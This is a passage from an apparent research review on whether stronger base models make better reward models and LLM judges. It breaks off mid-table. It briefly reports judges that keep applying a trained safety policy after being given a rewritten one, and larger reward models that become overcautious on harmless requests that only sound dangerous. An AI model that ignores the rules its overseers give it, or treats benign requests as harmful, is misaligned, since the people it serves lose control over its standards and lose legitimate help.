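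Some individual benchmark scores track the reward models' accuracy better than the average does. Coding and safety scores both fell after SFT, and so did the reward models' accuracy on Reasoning and Safety. Ahrabian and colleagues similarly suggest that the gains in mathematics didn't help because most Reasoning pairs are about code. This explanation is less convincing under RewardBench's usual scoring, which gives mathematics and code equal weight. Chat Hard doesn't fit the pattern, because the reward models got worse at noticing when a response missed the request even though the checkpoints got much better at following instructions.

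The drop in agreement may not be a general effect either. Malik and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from the same three checkpoints, using 270,000 preference pairs from the Tülu project, 80,000 from the company Skywork, or both datasets together. They tested the models on RewardBench 2. In most of this harder benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

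| Base model | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | | | 76.1 |

Between the SFT and final checkpoints, agreement fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points with either dataset alone but rose by half a point with both. Each score is the best of several training runs, and the SFT checkpoint had more runs, which gives it a small advantage. The later stages therefore don't reliably harm a reward model, but neither study found a clear benefit from them, even though the checkpoints' average benchmark score had improved considerably.

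Instruction training as a whole improves the resulting reward model. In a separate comparison of training stages, the 40-model study found that a reward model built on the original Llama 3.1 8B, which had no instruction training, scored 72.9%, while those built on five instruction-trained versions scored 80.2% to 84.2%. Malik and colleagues also found gains of 5 to 8 points from using the developers' own instruction-trained versions of Llama and Qwen.

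### Do particular strengths carry over?

Malik and colleagues conclude that specific abilities carry over from the base model to the reward model. Their best example is mathematics. The Tülu 3 report by Lambert and colleagues gives MATH scores of 69.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and 42.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen-based reward models also scored higher than the Llama-based ones on RewardBench 2's Math section, by 0.6 points with the Tülu data, 4.9 with the Skywork data and 9.9 with both. Qwen's lead in judging solutions was much smaller and less reliable than its 27-point lead in solving problems. The Math section has only 183 prompts, so each score has a standard error of more than 3 points.

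For Tülu 3, the evidence that a checkpoint's strengths carry over to its reward model depends on the dataset. Later checkpoints were better at Math and worse at Safety, and so were the reward models built on them with both datasets. With the Skywork data alone, the reward models built on later checkpoints were worse at Math and better at Safety.

Safety is a clearer counterexample. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B have almost identical safety scores in the Tülu 3 report (75.2 and 75.0), so those scores could not have predicted the differences between the reward models built on them. The Llama-based reward models beat the Qwen-based ones by 8 to 10 points on RewardBench 2's Safety section, whichever data Malik and colleagues used. In the 40-model study, however, the rating-based reward model built on Qwen did better than the one built on Llama on the original RewardBench's Safety section.

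The overall ranking also depends on the preference data. Llama 3.1 8B leads Qwen2.5 7B by about 6 points when the reward models are trained on either dataset alone, but trails it by half a point when they are trained on both. Most of that reversal comes from the Ties section, which tests whether a reward model treats equally correct answers alike. A base model's benchmark scores are the same whichever preference data is used, so they can't predict both rankings on their own.

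The Tülu 3 report allows one more rough check because it includes benchmark scores for six of the base models in the 40-model study: the three Tülu checkpoints, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. All six have between 7 and 10 billion parameters. Across them, the correlation between average benchmark score and the rating-based reward model's accuracy is −0.39. Gemma 2 9B has the lowest average but made the best reward model. Six models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, and Lambert and colleagues warn that formatting errors caused many of the lowest scores in their tables. Without Gemma, the correlation is roughly zero for the average and 0.90 for HumanEval+, though three of the remaining five are versions of one model. The HumanEval+ result fits the idea that coding scores are more informative than general ones when the test contains a lot of code.

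### More parameters and more preference data

Larger base models usually make better reward models, but the gains can be modest. Malik and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B version added 3.3 points on RewardBench 2, while the two models' own benchmark averages differ by 11 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports steady improvement across four Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the smaller ones gave more weight to a response's style than to its quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared existing reward models and found that those that output a single number gained only marginally from scaling up to 70 billion parameters, while generative reward models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

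Newer base models don't always make better reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that Qwen3 reasoning models consistently made worse Bradley-Terry reward models than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. It suggests that its preference data may be less suited to models with a thinking mode. Skywork's second-generation reward models show a similar pattern. Malik and colleagues report that on RewardBench 2, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1%, while the one built on the more recent Qwen3 8B scored 78.4%.

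Better preference data can outweigh large differences between base models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used 26 million curated pairs, and its reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B scored 89.9% on RewardBench. The same base model scored 67.8% in the 40-model study, where it was trained on HelpSteer2. Skywork's smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2%, higher than all but three of the 40 rating-based models. Some of Skywork's advantage may come from overfitting to the benchmark, as Land and Bikel's audit suggests for a larger model in the series. But the 22-point gap between the two Llama 3.2 1B scores is larger than almost any difference between base models in the 40-model study.

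Preference data also seems to reduce the importance of size. Each doubling of parameter count goes with about 5 more points on RewardBench for the 40 rating-based models, but only about 2 for Skywork's Qwen3 series. Scores near 90% have less room to rise, which probably explains part of the difference. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a similar result for a reward model started from WorldPM, a Qwen2.5 72B model already trained on 15 million preference pairs. That model was ahead early in training, but one started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 72B eventually caught up and slightly overtook it.

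### Values inherited from the base model

Two reward models can have the same accuracy and still rank responses differently. If each is right on 85% of pairs, they could disagree on as many as 30%, because their mistakes may fall on different pairs. Some of these differences come directly from the base model, but capability scores are unlikely to reveal them.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They identified words about agency (individual goals, such as success) and communion (relationships, such as love) using a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based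 models did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 2.3 agency words for the Llama group and none for the Gemma group.

The same difference was present in the language models before any reward training. To measure it, Christian and colleagues compared the probability that each language model gives to a word as its answer. They used the score

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

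where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. The logarithms show which model favours the word, and the first part gives little weight to words that neither model would use. Of some 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The gap between these two words appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and it generally grew with model size. Choosing a larger and more capable base model therefore wouldn't remove it.

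Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of them. Two earlier reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method preserved more of the base model by design.

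One-word answers are an unusual test, and the study didn't measure how often these biases change which response a reward model prefers in an ordinary pair. The biases probably matter little when one response contains a bug, and more when both responses are competent and people choose between them based on their values.

Malik and colleagues found another inherited preference that affects longer answers. They had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or a closely related one, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. A benchmark whose preferred responses often come from Llama would therefore slightly favour Llama-based reward models, whatever their base models' capability scores.

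## Are models that answer better also better judges?

Models that answer better are usually better judges too when the comparison spans weak and strong models. Among strong models the link is much weaker, and some older or smaller models judge as well as the newest. Most of the evidence comes from LLM judges, which are not trained as reward models. Using them avoids the training differences that complicate comparisons of reward models, but the results can't show how much of a base model's ability remains after reward-model training.

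### Ranking the same models twice

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked a group of models once by their answers and once by their judgements. They call the match between the two rankings generation-evaluation consistency. For a set of models M, a reference judge J and a set of prompts I, it is

c(M; J, I) = rank correlation between R_g and R_e

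where R_g ranks the models by how highly J rates their answers to the prompts, and R_e ranks them by how well they agree with J about which of two answers is better.

The relationship between answering well and judging well is a property of a group of models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) instead measures whether a single model's judgments as an evaluator agree with what it produced as a generator. A model could contradict itself often and still rank third in the group in both roles.

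Liu and colleagues ranked 15 models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, by how well they answer and by how well they judge, with GPT-4o as the reference judge. For the first ranking, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the researchers ranked the models by their share of wins. For the second, the 15 models judged the same pairs, and the researchers ranked them by their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa. GPT-4o judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which its verdict changed with the order.

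| Prompts | Rank correlation | Without the filter | Share of items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (500 difficult, mostly technical requests) | 0.971 | 0.793 | 50.7% |
| AlpacaEval (805 more open-ended requests) | 0.839 | 0.743 | 58.3% |
| WildBench (a balanced mix) | 0.938 | not reported | not reported |

The filter makes a large difference and is well justified. When GPT-4o picks whichever answer comes first, its two verdicts contradict each other, so a judge that picks the same answer in both orders can match only one of them, while a judge that shares GPT-4o's bias can match both. The unfiltered correlations are therefore probably too low. But the filtered correlations cover only the half of the comparisons on which GPT-4o picked the same answer in both orders, and a reward model also has to score close comparisons.

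### Replacing GPT-4o with people

A more serious weakness is that both rankings depend on GPT-4o's judgments. A model trained on text from OpenAI's systems might write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and also, as a judge, favor the same answers as GPT-4o. The correlation would then partly measure how closely models resemble GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they turned the filtered Arena-Hard pairs into AlignEval, a benchmark for judges. They tested 23 models on two versions, one labeled by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels but tenth with GPT-4o's. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar shift among small judges. Microsoft's Phi-4 ranked first at matching people's ratings of summaries but ninth at matching large models' ratings of conversations, though the change of task could also explain that drop.

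To answer the objection, Liu and colleagues compared AlignEval with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the models' answers. The two versions of AlignEval had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.89 with Chatbot Arena's ranking of the 23 models. The paper's headline figure of 0.94 comes from averaging each model's AlignEval rank with its rank on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. IFEval alone reaches 0.92, so adding the judging test improved the prediction only slightly.

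A less prominent result from Liu and colleagues is more relevant to human preferences. They also tested the 23 models as judges on HelpSteer3, a dataset of pairs labelled by people, and kept only the pairs with a strong preference. The models' agreement with these labels had a rank correlation of 0.81 with their Chatbot Arena ranking, which is also based on human preferences, so models that answered better still tended to be better judges.

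However, most of that correlation comes from the gap between weak and strong models. Among the 11 models ranked highest on Chatbot Arena, the published scores give a correlation of only 0.16. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7.

Popularity with voters also differs from capability. The paper includes scores on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers. Across the 23 models, these scores have a rank correlation of 0.87 with agreement on HelpSteer3. Among the same top 11, the correlation is 0.60, with an interval that just reaches zero. A capability test therefore seems to be at least as good a predictor of judging ability as the popularity of a model's own answers.

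Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found an even closer link among decision models, a new type of language model that chooses between given options and returns a probability without writing text. Across 12 of these models, average accuracy on three judging benchmarks correlated at 0.96 with the Jev Decision Index, a leaderboard of 53 datasets, none of them judging tasks. Without the weakest family of models, the correlation was 0.89. The correlation with a second leaderboard was 0.95 across nine models, or 0.78 without that family.

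This is close to what a developer would want to do, which is to predict a model's accuracy as a judge from a broad set of scores. But decision models do much the same thing in both settings, since picking the better response is another multiple-choice question. The link may be weaker for chat models, which have to write their answers. The link also doesn't extend to every kind of judging. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found no consistent predictor of accuracy among safety judges.

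### Comparing models and comparing questions

*Do Before You Judge* examined whether stronger models are better judges overall and whether a model judges better on the questions it can answer. The first could be true without the second. The paper's 11 judges, including Llama 3.1 405B and several Gemini, Gemma and Mistral models, answered questions from 21 tasks and then decided whether weaker models' answers to the same questions were correct. On every dataset, the judges that answered more questions correctly also tended to judge more accurately.

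For single questions, the study calculated a separate correlation for each judge. Let G be 1 if the judge answered a question correctly and 0 if not, let J be 1 if it judged the other model's answer correctly, and let A be 1 if that answer was in fact correct. The partial correlation between G and J, after removing the effect of A, is

r(G, J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

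Removing A matters because the judges were too lenient. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B marked too many answers correct, by about 20 percentage points. The judge and the weaker model both tend to get easy questions right, so a lenient judge will look accurate on the questions it can answer, even if it never checks the answers it is judging.

The study reports 33 of these partial correlations, one for each judge on each of three datasets. Twenty-five were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. The study concludes that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

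That conclusion is too strong. Each correlation covers a single judge, whose overall strength is the same on every question, so it can't reflect differences in strength between models. An invented example shows how models that answer better can also be better judges, even when no model judges more accurately on the questions it answers correctly. Each of three models answers 100 questions and judges another model's answers to them.

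| Model | Own answers correct | Judgements correct | Where its own answer was right | Where its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 60 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Middling | 60 | 70 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Strong | 80 | 80 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Across the three models, accuracy at answering correlates perfectly with accuracy at judging. Within each model the correlation is zero, because the model judges equally accurately whether or not it knows the answer. Pooling all 300 questions gives a correlation of only 0.06. Someone choosing a judge needs the comparison between models, and the correlation within a model is useful for deciding which of its verdicts to trust.

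The correlations in *Do Before You Judge* are also less weak than they sound. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, and judges with 80% accuracy on those and 52% on the rest. It then judges barely better than chance on the questions it gets wrong, yet the correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly is only 0.30.

Judges can also be better at ranking whole systems than at judging single responses. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a multilingual evaluation in which the larger judges ranked systems very much as people did, but agreed with them only moderately on single responses. Averaging explains this. Suppose system X gives the better response to 60% of prompts, and a judge is right on 70% of pairs. The judge will prefer X on about 54% of prompts, and over 1,000 prompts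 it will almost always put X ahead. Reward-model benchmarks measure agreement with human preferences on single pairs, so a judge that ranks systems well may still score poorly on these benchmarks.

### Do answering and judging share a cause?

If a judge has to solve a problem before it can tell which solution is right, giving it the solution should remove much of a strong model's advantage. Subramanian tested this on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which only one response is correct. Eleven of the 14 decision models scored between 69% and 85% without help. The same eleven scored between 90% and 93% when given a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6. Most of the differences in their unaided scores had therefore come from how well they worked out the answer.

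Reasoning had a similar effect. Qwen3.5 4B scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it had to give its verdict at once, and 84.0% when it could first write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. A reference was much less useful on RewardBench 2, where many requests have no single correct answer. Of the 14 decision models, 11 were less accurate there with a reference than with a checklist of general and prompt-specific questions.

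*Do Before You Judge* gave judges their own answers as references. This raised the partial correlation between answering and judging by about 0.35 on average. The method partly guarantees that increase, because a judge that compares responses with its own answer will tend to judge correctly only when that answer is correct. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

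Another way to look for a common cause is to train one ability and see whether the other improves. Yu, Sun and colleagues (*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, 2025) trained a judge from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. They first used about 20,000 examples, mostly step-by-step judgements by GPT-4o that matched known labels, and then 20,000 pairs of right and wrong judgements on harder cases. The judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the same model. It also averaged 83.4 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 83.1 for Alibaba's version.

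This is thin evidence that training a model to judge improves its general abilities, though Yu and colleagues take it as confirmation. They don't report the model's general scores before training, and about a fifth of their training data was not about judging. The small advantage comes entirely from two Chinese-language knowledge exams, and about 60% of the judging instructions in their method were in Chinese. On the other five benchmarks, their judge averaged slightly less than Alibaba's version (83.4 against 83.8).

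The experiment is better evidence that judging ability can vary independently of answering ability. Two models with nearly the same general scores differed by almost six points as judges because their developers had trained them differently. The largest gain was in RewardBench's Reasoning section, where the trained judge scored 98.8% against 87.5% for Alibaba's version, and labelled mathematics solutions were one of the main sources of training data. Solving ability may limit how well an unaided judge can perform, but a capability score doesn't measure how much a model has been trained to use that ability for judging.

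### Where more capability stops helping

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with human experts on 1,994 answers to questions, many of them about documents. Three experts scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer, and the judges did the same. To reach the top tier, a judge needed scores that correlated at 0.80 or more with the experts' average. Its kappa with the experts also had to be no more than one standard deviation below the experts' kappa with one another. Thirty-six judges passed the first test and 27 passed both. A stricter limit of half a standard deviation would have left 18.

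| Judge | Correlation with experts | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.86 | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.87 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | No |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.81 | No |

The Llama models became much better judges as their size increased to 70 billion parameters, but did not improve beyond that size. Three older or smaller open models judged at least as well as GPT-4.5, though their lead is too small to mean much. The lower scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat are harder to dismiss.

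The reference answers probably explain part of this, since a judge that has one doesn't need to know the answer itself. It mostly has to decide how much credit to give an incomplete answer, and a more capable model has no obvious advantage in guessing the experts' convention. *Judge's Verdict* is therefore weak evidence about judging without a reference. Mixtral 8x22B and two Llama 3.1 models also wrote some of the judged answers, which may have helped judges from those families.

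*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar plateau on ordinary preference pairs. The study tested 21 judges on 11,765 pairs from 17 datasets. People supplied about two thirds of the labels. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 47.9% with 0.8 billion parameters to 66.7% with 9 billion and 70.8% with 27 billion, but was 69.1% with 397 billion. The 27-billion model may have had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to screen the pairs. But the plateau also appears across families, where the eight judges with 24 to 32 billion parameters averaged 68.8% and the seven with 109 billion to 2.8 trillion averaged 68.9%.

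Disagreement among people limits how high these figures can go, and so do differences in priorities. Cao and colleagues asked each judge which response had more of each of 87 qualities, such as detail, warmth or correctness. Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons, counting only those where each judge gave the same answer whichever response came first. When the researchers kept the judges' answers about the qualities but fitted new weights for them to each dataset's labels, average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

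These judges therefore fell short in large part because they didn't know which qualities the labels favored, and a test with known answers can't measure that knowledge. Correctness was an exception to the general agreement. When two judges chose different responses, they agreed on which had the more correct final answer only 66% of the time, so better problem-solving could still help them judge correctness.

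Subramanian's four large chat models show the same contrast within one study. Their accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 70.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning. But when they rated single responses for helpfulness, their correlations with people's ratings were all between 0.43 and 0.44. Noise in the human ratings may partly explain why these correlations weren't higher. It may not fully explain it, because the best decision model reached 0.50, though its confidence interval overlaps theirs.

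## Which kinds of preference judgement follow general capability, and which do not?

General capability helps a reward model most when one of the two responses contains a mistake, and much less when both are sound and the label reflects somebody's taste. Safety judgements are a mixed case because they depend both on understanding the request and on where people draw the line between acceptable and harmful. Most of the evidence compares models of different sizes, so size has to serve as a proxy for the general capability factor.

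### Flaws, facts and taste

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired replies to the same question and labelled the one with more net votes as preferred. Their base models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on 12 sets of pairs from other sources, which they sorted by what the label rests on:

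- **Adversarial:** the rejected response has a deliberate flaw, such as an inserted factual error, or reads well but doesn't answer the question.
- **Objective:** one response is correct and the other is wrong, according to a known answer or a program that checks it.
- **Subjective:** the label records a preference. The sources are votes from Chatbot Arena, expert ratings from HelpSteer2, and choices made by GPT-4 in a benchmark called RMB.

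On the adversarial tests, the loss fell steadily with more training data for all three model sizes. On the objective tests, the smallest model didn't improve at all. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on short Python programs and checkable instructions, but got worse on harder material such as graduate-level science. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of the objective tests. On the subjective tests, no model improved with more data, and the two larger ones did about equally well.

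These trends mostly show the effect of more preference data, so they are only indirect evidence about the base model. They suggest that large base models, but not small ones, can learn to recognise correct answers from forum votes.

They also describe loss, not agreement. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A. A reward model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.95 has an average loss of 0.93. Both pick A, so both agree with 70% of people. A reward model's loss on contested pairs can therefore rise just because the model becomes more confident.

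A second experiment by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem and is closer to the choice a developer faces. They trained reward models on three public preference datasets, starting from the ordinary 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter base models, without the forum data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the larger base model added, after a correction for style.

| Test | What the label rests on | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
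|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Known answer | +6.7 | +6.8 | +11.1 |
| RM-Bench code | Correct or faulty program | +3.1 | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| MATH | Known answer | −1.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| OffsetBias | Deliberate flaw | +4.3 | +5.6 | +4.5 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | Mostly deliberate flaws | +3.6 | +7.0 | +2.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | People's votes | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| RMB helpfulness | GPT-4's preferences | +3.4 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
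| RMB harmlessness | GPT-4's safety judgements | −3.3 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

The larger base model predicted people's votes better, whichever dataset it was trained on, but the gain was small, probably in part because there is a low ceiling on how accurately votes can be predicted. If no predictor could match more than 75% of the votes, the average gain of 1.8 points would close about a sixth of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter models and that ceiling. The average gain of 8.2 points on MMLU-Pro closes about a quarter of the gap to 100%. The contrast between facts and taste is much smaller when gains are measured as a share of the remaining gap.

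The MATH row is a warning against treating all objective tests alike. The larger model had almost no advantage there, although it gained between 2 and 11 points on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs. (The table leaves out RewardBench's Chat section, where scores are again too close to the maximum to show much.)

### Does style explain the flat results?

Wang and colleagues suspect that style hides the benefits of scale on subjective tests. Their reward models' scores depended less on length and formatting as the models got larger and saw more data. Many voters like long, well-formatted responses, so a reward model whose scores no longer depend on style could agree with them less, even while it gets better at judging content.

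Some of their evidence supports this. Early in training, a reward model picked the preferred reply in 82% of forum pairs where that reply was longer, but in only 57% of pairs where it was shorter. As training continued, accuracy stayed level on the first group and rose on the second, while the loss rose on HelpSteer2's separate ratings of verbosity and complexity, which both correlate with length.

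To test the idea, they combined the reward model's judgement with a measure of style:

R = αD + β · Z

Here D is the difference between the two responses' reward scores, and Z contains the differences in their length and in their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Wang and colleagues chose the weights α and β that best fit each test's labels. Every reward model's predictions therefore include whatever style can predict, so any remaining difference between models must come from something else. Fitting α also corrects for overconfidence, since a small α shrinks score differences that are too large.

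With this correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on votes and expert ratings, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's choices. Style had therefore hidden some of the benefit of size. But more training data still brought no improvement. The correction barely changed the results on HelpSteer2's expert ratings, which had been flat from the start, so style can't explain the flat trend there.

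Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they corrected only for length and formatting, not for tone or cultural taste. Forum users and chatbot users may also want different things. In a smaller comparison, the same base model matched 62.8% of Chatbot Arena votes after training on 800,000 StackExchange pairs, and 55.1% after training on the same number from Reddit. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 62.9%. Some of what people prefer evidently carries over from mathematics answers to everyday chat, but agreement remained well below 70%.

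### When both responses are sound

The creative-writing test in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is meant to exclude mistakes altogether. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses, in genres from poetry to advertising. The researchers removed responses with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators then rated the rest for creativity, and at least two out of three had to agree on which response was better.

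Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9% agreement with these labels, and four reward models that output a single number averaged 52.7%. The correlation between the judges' reasoning ability and their accuracy was 0.08. With 14 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

Among judges from the same developer, however, the stronger model usually did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Opus beat Claude 4 Sonnet, and Doubao 1.5 Pro beat Doubao 1.5 Lite, by between 3 and 15 points in both languages. The exception was OpenAI, whose o3 did worse than the smaller o4-mini. Capability may well help a judge with matters of taste, but differences between developers are large enough to hide the effect.

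Some of those differences do not come from a lack of ability. On the Chinese pairs, o3 agreed with the annotators only 42.0% of the time, about four standard errors below chance, so it could evidently tell the responses apart but tended to prefer the ones the annotators liked less.

*Beyond Correctness* also concludes that a reward model with 27 billion parameters was no better than smaller ones. The evidence for this is weak, because that model's English scores are identical to another reward model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The results for generative reward models are more informative, and there differences in training evidently mattered more than size. Two models from the same series, both with 7 billion parameters, scored 81.8% and 56.8% in English, and a third with 14 billion scored 62.5%.

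In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 10,794 votes from LMArena on everyday creative and practical requests that don't need technical accuracy. Two annotators re-examined 50 of the response pairs and found both responses acceptable in more than 92% of cases.

Jia and colleagues then tested seven reward models on some of these votes. The models scored from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the votes. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.82, but the whole correlation comes from three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which took the top three places on both tests. Among the other four, the correlation is slightly negative, so the overall figure is weak evidence that a general skill at judging covers taste as well.

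The Skywork models probably owe their lead to their preference data. The other four models were built on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and scored below 63% on the votes, while Skywork's second-generation model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.7%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters can beat one with 70 billion on every benchmark it used except RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

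Capability helps a judge far more when the judge is told what to look for. Jia and colleagues asked GPT-4o to read each pair of responses and write two sets of criteria, one favouring each response. A criterion might be a preference for concise, direct answers. They then gave a judge one set and asked which response fitted it better.

| Judge | Criteria favour the response the user chose | Criteria favour the response the user rejected |
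|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.3% | 85.2% |

Without criteria, Qwen3 4B picked the user's choice 59.5% of the time, and training it on the votes raised this only to 64.6%. GPT-4o had seen both responses when it wrote the criteria, so they partly reveal the answer. The experiment is still good evidence that larger models are better at applying a given standard. Knowing which standard a particular voter is using is a separate problem, as Cao and colleagues' results also suggest.

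### Safety judgements

Safety labels usually come from a written policy, so a judge that knows a lot and follows instructions well should predict them well. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested this with ten general-purpose judges, from Cohere's 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya to GPT-5.2. The judges labelled individual requests and responses as safe or unsafe, which differs slightly from choosing between two responses.

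The study used three datasets. One has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which need local knowledge to understand. Another has 194 English requests that contain slang or refer to events from after July 2024. The third is a sample of 1,000 responses to unsafe requests, and the judge decides whether each response complied.

Scores on knowledge tests correlated with judging performance at about 0.62 on average on the multilingual dataset and 0.68 on the dataset of recent slang and events. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, did not correlate significantly with judging performance on any dataset. The researchers conclude that a model's capabilities don't indicate how well it judges safety.

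Ten judges are too few to support that conclusion. With a sample this small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 runs from roughly zero to 0.90, so knowledge could be an excellent predictor or a nearly useless one. The results show that choosing a safety judge by its benchmark scores is risky, but not that safety judgement is independent of those scores.

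The best judge also varied by task. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst on the multilingual requests but the best on recent slang and events. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the best judge in Korean but only seventh in Japanese. Some of this is probably noise, since the English dataset has just 61 unsafe requests, and a judge that catches 65% of them has a standard error of about 6 points.

Some of the capability scores also look doubtful. In the study, Tiny Aya ranked first on a Korean knowledge test and last as a judge of Korean requests. It would be surprising if such a small model knew more than the much larger models tested, and an error in its knowledge score would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

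Another experiment helps explain why a model's skill at following instructions didn't predict how well it judged. The researchers rewrote the safety policy in two ways. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sex as unsafe. The other treated even neutral information on a sensitive subject as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. Removing the policy hardly affected their accuracy.

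The judges could understand the new rules. When the researchers presented the same rules as a way of sorting requests into "category 1" and "category 2", without mentioning safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. They had apparently learned a safety policy in training and kept applying it. You can't tell from a general capability score what that policy is, or how closely it matches the policy used to produce a set of human labels.

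Reward models can also apply a different standard of harm from the benchmark's. As Wang and colleagues trained on more forum data, the loss on RMB's harmlessness pairs fell for the smallest model, levelled off for the 7-billion-parameter model and rose for the 72-billion-parameter model. They attribute this partly to harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. The larger models still recognised real harm well but became more cautious about these requests. If that explanation is right, greater capability made their standard stricter than the benchmark's, which lowered their agreement with it.

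### How people rate a model's own answers

Two older studies compared benchmark scores with ratings of a model's own answers. They show which human preferences correlated with general capability in earlier models, though the ratings don't measure how well a model judges answers.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extracted the first principal component from 12 capability benchmarks. It explained 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores on this component and their results on other tests, with every test scored so that higher was better.

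| Test | What it measures | Correlation with the component |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | How often people prefer the model's answers | 0.62 |
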